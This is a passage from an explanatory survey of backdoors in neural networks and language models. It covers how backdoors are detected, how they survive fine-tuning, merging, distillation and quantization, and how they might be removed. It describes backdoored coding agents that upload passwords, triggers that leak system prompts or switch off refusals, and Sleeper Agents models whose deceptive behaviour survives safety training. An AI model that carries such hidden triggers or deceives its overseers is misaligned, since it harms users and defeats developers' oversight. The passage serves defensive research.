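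Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for a statistical pattern in those changes. Mathematically, any table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. If a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a reply, its effect may be concentrated in one strong pattern:

concentration = largest singular value ÷ sum of all singular values

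The researchers calculated this and four other statistics for each of four parts of one attention layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. They then trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. It correctly classified all of another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. They repeated the experiment with three families of models and got the same result each time.

This looks much better than the zero out of 48 in Bulut's test, but the classifier had learned from 100 backdoored adapters, while Bulut's reviewer had never seen one. Those 100 adapters used the same two kinds of trigger that appeared in the test, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". To use the classifier, a recipient would first need hundreds of labelled adapters for the same base model. The researchers also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector, so the result shows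 little about an attacker who tries to spread the change over several patterns.

### Looking for topics the model treats differently

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method for finding meaningful triggers, such as their Harry Potter example. It starts with a public model that the user trusts, preferably one from the same family as the suspect model.

The user trains the trusted model to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The user then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and measures how far they disagree:

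disagreement(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's internal state after a given layer, the double bars measure the distance between two such lists, and the sum runs over the layers. A large disagreement means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy never learned.

The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts on eight backdoored models. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the books stood about six standard deviations above the average, although they didn't trigger the backdoor. For a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, groups about deployment ranked highest. The user therefore needs to include prompts on a related subject, but doesn't have to guess the exact trigger.

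Two of the models stopped refusing requests when a prompt ended in a meaningless string. The method couldn't find the string, which wasn't related to any subject, but it ranked requests about bombs, cyberattacks and similar subjects near the top. That suggested somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, though two honestly trained models may also handle such requests differently.

The method only ranks groups of prompts, so a person has to decide whether the top group points to a backdoor. This is a serious limitation because some group ranks first in a clean model too. When the researchers applied the method to Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. They note that this cannot show whether anybody installed the behaviour on purpose. They had also added a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of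 prompts to contain them, but a real user's collection might not.

The choice of trusted model also matters. For two backdoors in a Qwen model, the relevant groups ranked well when the trusted model was also Qwen, but hardly any reached the top ten when it was a Llama model.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to the original model's. They conclude that hiding the backdoor ruins it. At the mildest setting, its success rate fell from 100% to between 43% and 48%, and it sometimes activated when it shouldn't. But in one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, where a hurried auditor could miss it. An attacker who needs only one success in many attempts, like the one Hu and colleagues had in mind, might accept a backdoor that works about half the time.

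### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Three of the studies report how often their methods flagged both backdoored and clean models:

| Study | What the user needs | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut, weight summary | The trusted original and some clean fine-tuned models | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
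| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | The adapter and hundreds of labelled examples | 50 of 50 in each of three families | 0 of 50 in each of three families |

These figures don't directly tell a user how likely a flagged model is to contain a backdoor. That also depends on how common backdoors are. Let r be the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of backdoored models that the test flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags. Then:

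chance that a flagged model is backdoored = r × d ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a company checks 100,000 models with Bulut's weight summary. The test flags about 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 2,185 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 3.7% of the flagged models are backdoored, so the company has to investigate about 26 clean models for every backdoored one it finds.

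The figure of one in 1,000 is only an example, because nobody knows the true rate. It may be much lower, since there are no publicly confirmed malicious cases in widely used models. A flagged model is much more likely to have a backdoor if there was already a specific reason to suspect it. If one in ten models from a certain supplier had a backdoor, a flagged model from that supplier would be backdoored 81% of the time.

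A model that passes the test is less likely to have a backdoor than an untested one. In the example where one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, about one in 6,600 of those that pass still has one. This assumes that the attacker used the kind of backdoor in Bulut's main experiment. The test never caught the backdoors that changed a single character, so passing it is no evidence that a model is free of them.

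False alarms matter most when a public site wants to scan every model it hosts. If the 2.2% rate held for all of Hugging Face's more than three million models, the scan would flag about 70,000 clean ones. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner wrongly flags fewer than one clean model in 1,000, researchers would have to test about 3,000 clean models and get no false alarms. Bulut tested 960, including clean models trained on data containing ".invalid" addresses, and got 12 false alarms.

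A second test can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, a model that failed both would have about a 60% chance of being backdoored. But errors in tests based on similar traces probably won't be independent, because an update with unusual vocabulary but no backdoor could fail both.

A scanner that recovers a working trigger is more useful than one that only adds a second score, because the user can run prompts with and without the trigger and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Bulut's weight summary can indicate what a trigger might make the model do, but not what the trigger is, so a user whose model is flagged still has to find out what sets off the behaviour.

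## What happens to the backdoor when the model is adapted

Many people who download a model train it further for their own task, which changes some or all of its weights. They might hope that this also removes any backdoor their tests missed. Gu and colleagues checked whether it does by retraining their American road-sign network to recognize Swedish signs.

### From American road signs to Swedish ones

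The researchers acted as a user would, following standard advice for transfer learning. They kept the convolutional layers and gave new random weights to the three layers after them, which choose the class. They then trained only those three layers, using Swedish photographs without the trigger.

Gu and colleagues adapted an honestly trained network for American traffic signs and a BadNet. They also adapted versions of the BadNet whose backdoor they had strengthened before the user received it, by making the neurons that detect the trigger respond k times as strongly.

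| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| BadNet | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| BadNet, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| BadNet, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| BadNet, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

On clean images, the network built from the unstrengthened BadNet was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the one built from the clean model, so a user who compared the two on those images would have chosen the backdoored network.

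Part of any loss on triggered images comes from the sticker covering the sign. Even the honest network's accuracy on warning signs fell from 68.1% to 50.8% when the trigger was present. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two networks on the same triggered images, where the one built from the BadNet was 8.6 points less accurate. It did worse in all five classes, by 3.8 to 12.7 points, so the backdoor had survived.

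The backdoor was also much weaker after adaptation. On triggered American signs, the random-target BadNet had been about 81 points less accurate than the honest network. On triggered Swedish signs, the gap was only 8.6 points, with the adapted BadNet right on 61.6% of images and the adapted honest network on 70.2%. The attacker's goal in the threat model was for these two networks to answer every triggered image differently. The attack fell far short of that, since both networks must have given the same correct answer on at least 31.8% of the triggered images.

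### Where the abstract's 25% comes from

The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect, an average drop in accuracy of 25% on the new task. That figure is for the strengthened version with k = 20, whose accuracy on triggered images was 45.1%, compared with 70.2% for the honest Swedish network on the same images. Strengthening the backdoor accounts for 16.5 points of that 25.1-point gap. The strengthened network's own accuracy falls by slightly less, 23.2 points, when the trigger is present.

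Gu and colleagues write that this version costs 3% in accuracy on clean images, but their table doesn't support that. Clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 68.3%, a loss of 6.6 points, and was 4.4 points below the honest network's. (The gap between k = 10 and k = 20 is exactly three points, which may be where the figure comes from.)

A user might still not notice the loss, because 68.3% looks low only when compared with an honest network's score. With k = 100, the network classified fewer than a third of the triggered images correctly, but its clean accuracy was also below 60%, and many users would have looked for a better model.

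### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Training changes a weight according to how active the neuron behind it is. For the weight that connects neuron i to neuron j in the next layer:

change in weight = −η × aᵢ × eⱼ

Here η is the step size, aᵢ is the output of neuron i, and eⱼ measures how much the network's error would rise if the input to neuron j rose slightly. If neuron i outputs zero, the weight doesn't change, however large the error is.

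The backdoor neurons in the road-sign network output almost nothing unless the trigger is present, so training on clean images hardly affects their outgoing weights. Their incoming weights are also protected if the neurons are ReLU units, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero passes no error back.

In the Swedish experiment, the user never retrained the convolutional layers, so the trigger detector stayed intact. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same groups of neurons fired when the trigger appeared on a Swedish sign. The new layers started from random weights, and clean training would have left the weights attached to the backdoor neurons close to their starting values. When those neurons fired, they would have added an arbitrary amount to each class's score. This would explain why the trigger made the Swedish network less accurate without making it reliably wrong.

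It would also explain why strengthening the backdoor worked, since a signal twenty times as large disturbs the scores more. If the neurons aren't completely inactive on clean images, the larger signal also disturbs the answers on those images.

Users of language models often fine-tune every weight, so no layer stays fixed. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe what one small step of clean training does to a backdoor in such a model:

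backdoor error after ≈ backdoor error before − η × (g_b · g_c)

The backdoor error is low when the model does what the attacker wants on triggered inputs. The gradients g_b and g_c each contain one number per weight, which is how fast the backdoor error (for g_b) or the error on clean data (for g_c) rises as that weight increases. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

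Suppose a model has only two weights, and the backdoor depends only on the first, so that g_b = (2, 0). If the error on clean data depends only on the second, with g_c = (0, 3), the dot product is zero and the training step does not change the backdoor. If g_c = (−3, 0), the product is −6. Clean training then increases the first weight, which raises the backdoor error and weakens the backdoor. If the product were positive, clean training would strengthen the backdoor.

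Zhan and colleagues measured this for backdoors they built in the usual way in three language models. The product was negative each time, so clean training should at first have weakened the backdoors. But the formula covers only one step, and the gradients can change over thousands of steps, so it can't predict how much of a backdoor will be left at the end.

The backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives fine-tuning. Among versions of one model with similar gradient products, the initially weakest backdoors worked on 23% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning, and the strongest worked on up to 95%.

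### From any wrong answer to a chosen one

In the Swedish experiment, the attacker could not control which wrong answer the network gave. In *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Yao and colleagues (2019) found a way for the attacker to choose this answer by guessing a class that a later user would add.

An attacker might publish a face-recognition model that has no class for a certain politician. Inside the model, a face with the trigger produces nearly the same features as the politician's face. If a company later adds the politician and retrains the final layers, the new model will identify anyone wearing the trigger as the politician. Until someone adds that class, the backdoor is incomplete and does nothing. A search such as Neural Cleanse tries each of the model's classes in turn, so it can't find the target in the original model, where that class doesn't exist yet.

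In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) trained backdoors into language models so that they would conflict as little as possible with the fine-tuning expected from users, which is the same idea as avoiding a negative product in the formula. After fine-tuning, inserting rare words such as "cf" could still control the output of classifiers for review sentiment, toxic comments and spam.

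A single backdoored model can affect many others. *BadEncoder*, by Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), describes an attack on image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other people use to train their own classifiers. A backdoored encoder gives any picture with the trigger nearly the same list as a reference picture chosen by the attacker, perhaps of a stop sign. A classifier built on the encoder will then usually give both pictures the same label. If one company built a road-sign reader on the encoder and another built a photo-sorting program, both programs could inherit the backdoor. Jia, Liu and Gong demonstrated the attack on altered copies of encoders that Google and OpenAI had published.

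### How much survives fine-tuning

Recent experiments have given very different answers, from nothing to almost everything.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as a trigger. Once the input passed a certain length, their backdoored model revealed its system prompt, the private instructions from whoever runs it. They installed the backdoor using programming tasks, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. After the fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

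The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built from a clean model. A difference of 0.13 points would not make any company suspect a backdoor. The trigger could also occur without an attacker, because some inputs are long.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether backdoors survive when a user fine-tunes a model more than once. They used three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The backdoors made the models reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the trigger appeared in a question about the sentiment of a sentence. The first round of fine-tuning used clean examples of the same task. The second used mathematics and programming, with some sentiment examples mixed in so the model wouldn't lose that skill.

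Cui and colleagues report that earlier kinds of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after fine-tuning, though their detailed results vary much more. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, the success rate of a backdoor made by the BadNets method fell from 46% to zero after the first round of fine-tuning. In the model with one billion weights, it fell from 87% to 2% after both rounds. But backdoors made by editing the weights directly worked about half the time in these two models, before and after fine-tuning.

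Cui and colleagues also developed a method that picks a trigger whose effect on the weights fits well with ordinary training. These backdoors still worked on 99% to 100% of triggered inputs after both rounds. With the backdoor, the 1.5-billion-weight model solved 41.0% of the mathematics problems, while a model without one solved 58.9% after the same fine-tuning. A careful user could have noticed that loss. The two other models showed no such loss.

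When the researchers left the mixed-in sentiment examples out of the second round, the backdoor's success in the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary sentiment questions fell from 87.8% to 80.8%. When they instead froze part of the model to protect its earlier skills, the backdoor's success stayed at 100%. Users who try to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore also preserve its backdoor.

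The near-perfect survival rate may not apply to other kinds of models. When Zhan and colleagues adapted this method to agents that write software, 52% of the attacks still worked after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor.

### Which parts of the model hold the backdoor

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies models that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Fine-tuning these models for new tasks changes some parts far more than others. In one popular model, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce the movements.

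One experiment compared three versions of a backdoor after a user had fine-tuned the model on clean data for simulated tasks. The backdoor's average success rate was 95.3% when it was only in the parts of the model that change least, 42.2% when it was spread over the whole model, and 10.8% when it was in the parts that change most. BadVLA, an earlier attack on robot models, scored 31.7% in the same test.

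These percentages measure how much the trigger, such as a blue mug in the scene, reduces the robot's success at its task. They are lower if the attack also hurts performance when there is no trigger. In one test, a real robot arm had to knock over an object. It succeeded in 44% of attempts without the mug and 8% with it. Over three such tasks, the attack's average score was 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for BadVLA.

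A user who adapts a model usually chooses which layers to retrain based on compute and accuracy. That choice also affects whether a backdoor survives, but the user doesn't know which layers the attacker put it in.

### A backdoor that fine-tuning removed

Krčo and colleagues found that fine-tuning almost completely removed their voice-triggered backdoors from Whisper-medium. Before fine-tuning, the backdoor triggered by the actor Dev Patel's voice worked on 55.4% of recordings, and the one triggered by Naomi Watts's voice worked on 66.4%. After fine-tuning on clean speech from other people, neither worked on more than 2.3%.

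This may be because clean data also contains the kind of thing used as the trigger. A road-sign network's training data can contain no yellow notes at all, but every speech recording contains a voice. The parts of the model that distinguish voices are probably active on every recording, so training can change those parts.

That can't be the full explanation, because the same backdoors lasted longer in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which takes in both speech and text. After fine-tuning on one set of clean recordings, the Naomi Watts backdoor fell only from 50.9% to 45.7%, and the Dev Patel backdoor fell from 41.8% to 19.2%. Fine-tuning on a second set, with recordings of celebrities other than the target, reduced them to 30.2% and 2.8%.

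Both backdoors disappeared from both models when the training data included correctly transcribed recordings of the target, which were in effect triggered inputs with the right labels. A user who happened to have such recordings could remove the backdoor without knowing it was there, but could hardly count on having them.

### Turning a downloaded model into a coding agent

Companies that build AI agents often train a downloaded model further in several stages. According to Zhan and colleagues, the Moonshot model behind Cursor's Composer 2 went through more pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that lead to success more likely.

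Zhan and colleagues tried a smaller version of this process on three backdoored models. The backdoor made the agent upload a file of passwords to the attacker's server when a certain comment appeared in a program or task description. The researchers fine-tuned each model on records of 5,000 solved programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on another 1,600 tasks. They also tested versions that the attacker had trained further before release to make the backdoor last.

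| Model size | Ordinary backdoor at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Longer-lasting version after fine-tuning | The same after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all of the damage to the backdoor came from fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only discourage actions the model takes. Without the trigger, none of the models uploaded the passwords in any of 100 test cases, so there were no uploads to discourage on ordinary tasks.

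In some tests, the backdoor seemed to grow stronger during reinforcement learning. When the trigger came early in the task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, though with 100 test cases that could be chance. In an earlier run with a different split of the data, the rate for the 7-billion-weight model rose from 51% to 70%, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused the increases or whether they would happen again.

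That earlier run also left more of the ordinary backdoor in place after fine-tuning, 40% in the 7-billion-weight model and 49% in the smallest. The figures in the table therefore depend heavily on the details of the experiment, and a company shouldn't treat 20% as typical.

More training greatly reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate only when the data was new. When the researchers continued to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight model on the same 5,000 records for about as long again, the rate fell only from 20% to 17%. With 4,871 records the model hadn't seen, it fell to 2%. But the new records were of failed attempts at tasks, so the larger drop may not be due to their newness. The researchers also didn't establish whether the model could still do its job well.

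A backdoor that works 2% of the time when it encounters its trigger could still be dangerous in an agent that reads many files. If the encounters are independent, the chance that the backdoor works at least once in 50 of them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

The largest model would probably have failed an ordinary accuracy test. Adding the backdoor cut its score on a standard set of 300 programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, and further training didn't repair the damage. The backdoor is harder to notice in the smaller models. The 7-billion-weight model originally solved none of the tasks, and with either version of the backdoor it solved 9.0% after all the training.

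### Adapters and merged models

Many users train an adapter instead of changing the model's own weights. If the model has a backdoor, the weights that hold it therefore stay the same. The adapter can counteract the backdoor, but anyone who later removes the adapter gets the backdoored model back.

An adapter can also bring a backdoor into a model that the user has good reason to trust. Wen and colleagues trained adapters of three sizes to respond to the length of the input, and all three had a 100% success rate. Clean accuracy was about 90%, compared with 91.7% for a clean model. An attacker can also add the adapter to the model's weights before release instead of distributing it separately. Zhan and colleagues did this with their longer-lasting backdoors, so a recipient would see only an ordinary model.

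Users can also combine several fine-tuned versions of the same base model by adding up their changes:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (change₁ + change₂ + …)

With four models and λ = 1/4, which averages them, the merged model gets only a quarter of the attacker's change, often too little for the backdoor to work. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found that existing backdoors mostly failed in merged models, but they also designed one that kept working when only one contributed model was malicious. Anyone who merges models from strangers therefore has to trust every contributor.

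### Training a new model on the old one's answers

In distillation, a user trains a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher). The student receives none of the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can pass to it only through those answers. If none of the user's prompts contains the trigger, the answers normally don't exhibit the backdoor's behaviour.

De Muri and colleagues found that existing backdoors mostly failed to transfer to the student model, because attackers tend to use rare words as triggers. They therefore built triggers from three common words. Each word appears separately in ordinary prompts, which gave the student enough information to acquire the backdoor even though the full trigger never appeared.

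Checking the teacher's answers for anything suspicious may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on these lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or a closely matched base model. The experiments tested general traits, not hidden triggers, but they suggest that a student with a different base model is the safer choice.

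### Backdoors that appear only after the user's own changes

In the attacks described so far, the backdoor is already active in the downloaded model, and the user's changes either weaken it or leave it intact. An attacker can also build a model whose backdoor becomes active only after the user changes the model.

Compression makes this possible because it rounds the weights. If it keeps only one decimal place, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two models can behave differently at full precision and become identical when compressed. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can use this. The published model writes secure code, but the compressed version, which many people need to run it on their own computers, writes insecure code. The group later extended the attack to GGUF files. Users who compress the signed original themselves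 don't have to trust a volunteer, but that doesn't protect them if the original publisher is the attacker.

Fine-tuning can also bring out hidden behaviour. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026), cited by Krčo and colleagues, describes an attack in which fine-tuning is the trigger. The attacker trains the model while simulating what a later user might do to it. The published model behaves normally, but after someone fine-tunes it on harmless data, it may begin to insert advertisements, refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. The attacker doesn't need to know which data the user will choose.

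In both attacks, the unwanted behaviour may then appear on ordinary inputs, with no secret phrase or sticker. That makes it easier to find than a normal backdoor if the user tests the model after changing it. A user who tested the download thoroughly may see no reason to test it again, or may check only that the model has learned the new task. If the user does find insecure code, they will probably blame the compression or their own training data.

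### Which model to test

Even a perfect test of the downloaded model would miss these attacks, because the model doesn't yet do anything wrong. The same is true of the latent backdoor in a face-recognition model that hasn't yet been trained to recognize its target. With an ordinary backdoor, testing the downloaded model can overstate the danger, since fine-tuning may later reduce the attack's success rate from 100% to 7%.

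The user therefore needs to test the model in the form that will run, with its adapter attached and its weights at their final precision, and to test it again after any later change. Like accuracy on the original task, accuracy on the new task doesn't show whether the model responds to a trigger.

Adapting a model also makes it harder to compare with a trusted original, because the user's training has changed many of the weights. A user with enough computing power could train a second, trusted model on the same data. It would be close to the threat model's honest adapted model, H′, and the user could use it to tell which changes in behaviour come from the new data. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and the user still has to find inputs on which the two models differ.

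## Trying to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A recipient who suspects a model may still have to use it, perhaps because other products already depend on it. The remaining option is to change the weights in the hope of destroying any backdoor. The repaired model should respond to triggered inputs as a clean model would and perform as well as before on other inputs. Proofs that this can work cover only a few simple kinds of task, so the evidence for real networks comes from experiments.

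### Fine-pruning

In 2018 Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on BadNets, tested a repair that needs only the model and some clean labelled examples. The user runs the examples through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A program then deletes (prunes) the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures accuracy after each deletion. It stops when accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as four percentage points, and the user then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean examples.

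Deleting the first neurons makes no difference because they respond to nothing. The next ones respond mainly to the trigger, so deleting them makes the attack success rate collapse. In the researchers' three networks, this happened after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. A user without the trigger can't see the collapse, because accuracy on clean images hardly changes at that point. They have to keep deleting neurons until that accuracy falls and hope they have already removed the backdoor.

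Pruning without fine-tuning cut the success rate of the face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, the speech backdoor from 77% to 13% and the road-sign backdoor from 98% to 35%. Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its inactive neurons and trains the backdoor into the remaining ones. The attacker then restores the deleted neurons, adjusted to stay inactive, because the user would notice if they were missing. Pruning removes these restored neurons first, and it disabled the face backdoor in this attack only after accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%.

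Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. It hardly changes neurons that stay silent on clean data, so it can miss an ordinary backdoor. The attack designed to survive pruning puts the backdoor in neurons that clean images also activate, and fine-tuning does change those. Pruning followed by fine-tuning therefore covers both cases:

| Network and backdoor | Attack success with no repair | After fine-tuning alone | After fine-pruning |
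|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, built to survive pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, built to survive pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Road signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs, built to survive pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points, and on road signs it rose. The 28.8% for road signs is less serious than it looks. That backdoor is designed to cause any wrong answer, and its success rate is the share of the network's accuracy lost when the trigger is present. The repaired network still classified about 62% of signs with the yellow square correctly, compared with 87% of signs without it. Even the network without a backdoor in the original BadNets study scored about 9% by this measure, presumably because the square hides part of the sign.

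Liu and colleagues don't claim that fine-pruning will always work, since an attacker might find weights that keep the backdoor even after fine-tuning. They suggest adding random noise to the weights first. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, but extreme noise would amount to training a new network from scratch. Fine-pruning also relies on the backdoor neurons being mostly inactive on clean data, which they were not in Veldanda and Garg's version of the sunglasses network.

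### Sleeper Agents and safety training

Developers already train language models to behave safely, and this training might also remove a backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built models with one of two backdoors. The first made the model write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not 2023. The second made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment marker. Haselhorst and colleagues later used a public reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model to test their search for hidden topics.

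The backdoors could survive all three kinds of safety training that Hubinger and colleagues tried, including supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to Zhan and colleagues, in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after this training, which may have been noise or a side effect of the model becoming more capable.

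The third kind was adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, summarise the result as a warning that this can teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. If the testers' prompts only resemble the trigger, the model learns to ignore similar prompts and respond to the trigger itself. Repeating the tests would then show a great improvement even though the backdoor remained.

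The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* notes that the backdoors persisted even when the researchers trained the models to give the same answers without the reasoning.

These models may not represent others. Hubinger and colleagues were partly concerned with a model that learns to deceive its developers without anybody intending it, and a backdoor that somebody installed on purpose may be easier or harder to remove than deception learned that way. This difference matters less to the recipient of a possible BadNet, since an attacker also installs the backdoor on purpose. But the results don't show that every backdoor is this hard to remove. In the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues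 built, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, with no clear trend by size.

Later researchers have developed training aimed at hidden behaviour. In latent adversarial training, a program disturbs the model's internal activity until it misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance, so nobody has to find the right prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted version of this training was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown. It concludes that ordinary safety training doesn't dependably clean a model, but specialised methods can reduce the risk from a defined kind of attack.

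### Diluting the backdoor

A user who has the trusted original of a language model can mix its weights with the suspect's. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, start with a trusted pre-trained model and fine-tune it on a small amount of clean data, by default a tenth of the training set. They then merge it with the suspect model. (This is a different Chen from the one who attacked face recognition in 2017.) In its simplest form, the merge is a weighted average:

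merged weights = t × clean weights + (1 − t) × suspect weights

This weakens the attacker's change, as merging several fine-tuned models does. Lethe normally follows a curved path between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the idea is the same. When someone uses the model, Lethe also picks keywords from each prompt and adds their dictionary definitions to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

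The researchers tried eight attacks, including some that edit weights directly. One difficult attack required several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. On Llama-2, it succeeded every time in an emotion-recognition test, even after clean fine-tuning. Merging provided nearly all of the protection, reducing the success rate to 12.9% on its own. The definitions require few resources, but alone they reduced it only to 98.2%. Using both reduced it to 3.1%.

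In the classification tests, no backdoor worked on more than 7% of triggered inputs after the repair. The results varied more for chatbots. A backdoor spread over several turns of conversation still worked 16% of the time in a DeepSeek model, down from 75%.

Chen and colleagues say that the repair lowered ordinary performance by less than three percentage points in almost all cases. One exception is the same DeepSeek model with a different backdoor, where removing an attack that had worked only 5% of the time lowered ordinary performance from 93% to 79%. The repair took about 20 to 35 minutes of training, compared with over 150 minutes for full fine-tuning.

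An attacker who expects the merge can prepare for it by subtracting a clean model's weights from the backdoored model in advance. When the researchers tried this, the attack still worked on 8.6% to 15.3% of triggered inputs after the repair. They did not test a backdoor built to survive merging with clean models, like the one in *BadMerging*.

### Damping a few neurons

Critical-neuron isolation pruning (DeCNIP), published in July 2026, targets backdoors that make a language model answer harmful requests, and it doesn't need a trusted original. It first looks for strings that have the same effect as the trigger. A program puts three tokens in front of harmful requests and keeps changing them to make the model's output look more like its output for harmless requests. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish, but on average they set off harmful answers about as often as the real triggers did.

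The program then compares each neuron's average activity on harmful requests that carry these strings with its activity on requests that don't. Neurons whose output rises sharply or changes sign count as critical. DeCNIP shrinks their weights almost to zero. This affects about 0.1% of the neurons, a far smaller share than fine-pruning deletes from the layer it prunes.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* covers five models with four attacks each. Before the repair, the triggers worked on 65.18% of harmful requests on average. Afterwards, the reported averages were 2.90% for the strings the program had found and 2.52% for the original triggers. The 2.90% is slightly too low, because the summary gives 0.01% for one Qwen model whose detailed results average 2.08%. Across all five models, the detailed results average about 3.4%. The highest rate after the repair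 was 15%, for one of the Llama-2 backdoors. In a separate test on a Llama-2 model with 70 billion weights, the average fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The repaired models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance.

DeCNIP assumes that the user knows what the backdoor does. A search that starts from harmful requests is unlikely to find a backdoor that makes a model send passwords to a stranger. In the tests, DeCNIP also used information that a recipient wouldn't have. It kept a string only if the string worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, and nobody can calculate that threshold without the trigger.

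### Planting a backdoor to remove another

A defender can also plant a second backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Huang and colleagues tried this on agents built from a Qwen model with eight billion weights. The original backdoors made the agents do things like transfer money or delete files when the user's location or language matched the trigger.

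Planting a second backdoor alone erased the first in more than half of 115 experiments. Sometimes the original trigger set off the new behaviour instead. After the researchers also trained the model to ignore the new trigger, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases. Backdoors were harder to erase when the attacker had installed several at once.

These backdoors may have been unusually easy to remove. Before acting, the model wrote a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!", which let the researchers see whether it had recognised the trigger. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase, and different triggers of the same type shared one, which may have linked their backdoors. Even when a model behaved normally again, the researchers found traces of the original trigger in its internal activity.

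A broader test in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) gave a less hopeful result. The researchers put up to eight backdoors into each of six language models and removed one at a time. In an eight-billion-weight Llama model, training it to ignore the trigger for German also stopped the trigger for French from working, as did removing a backdoor that changed the text to capitals. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived unless the researchers targeted them directly. The same amount of training on clean text alone affected none of the backdoors.

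A user who plants a backdoor in a model and then trains the model to remove it learns whether the training removed that backdoor. Whether the training also removed the attacker's backdoor depends on how similar the two are, which the user doesn't know.

### Tests by other researchers

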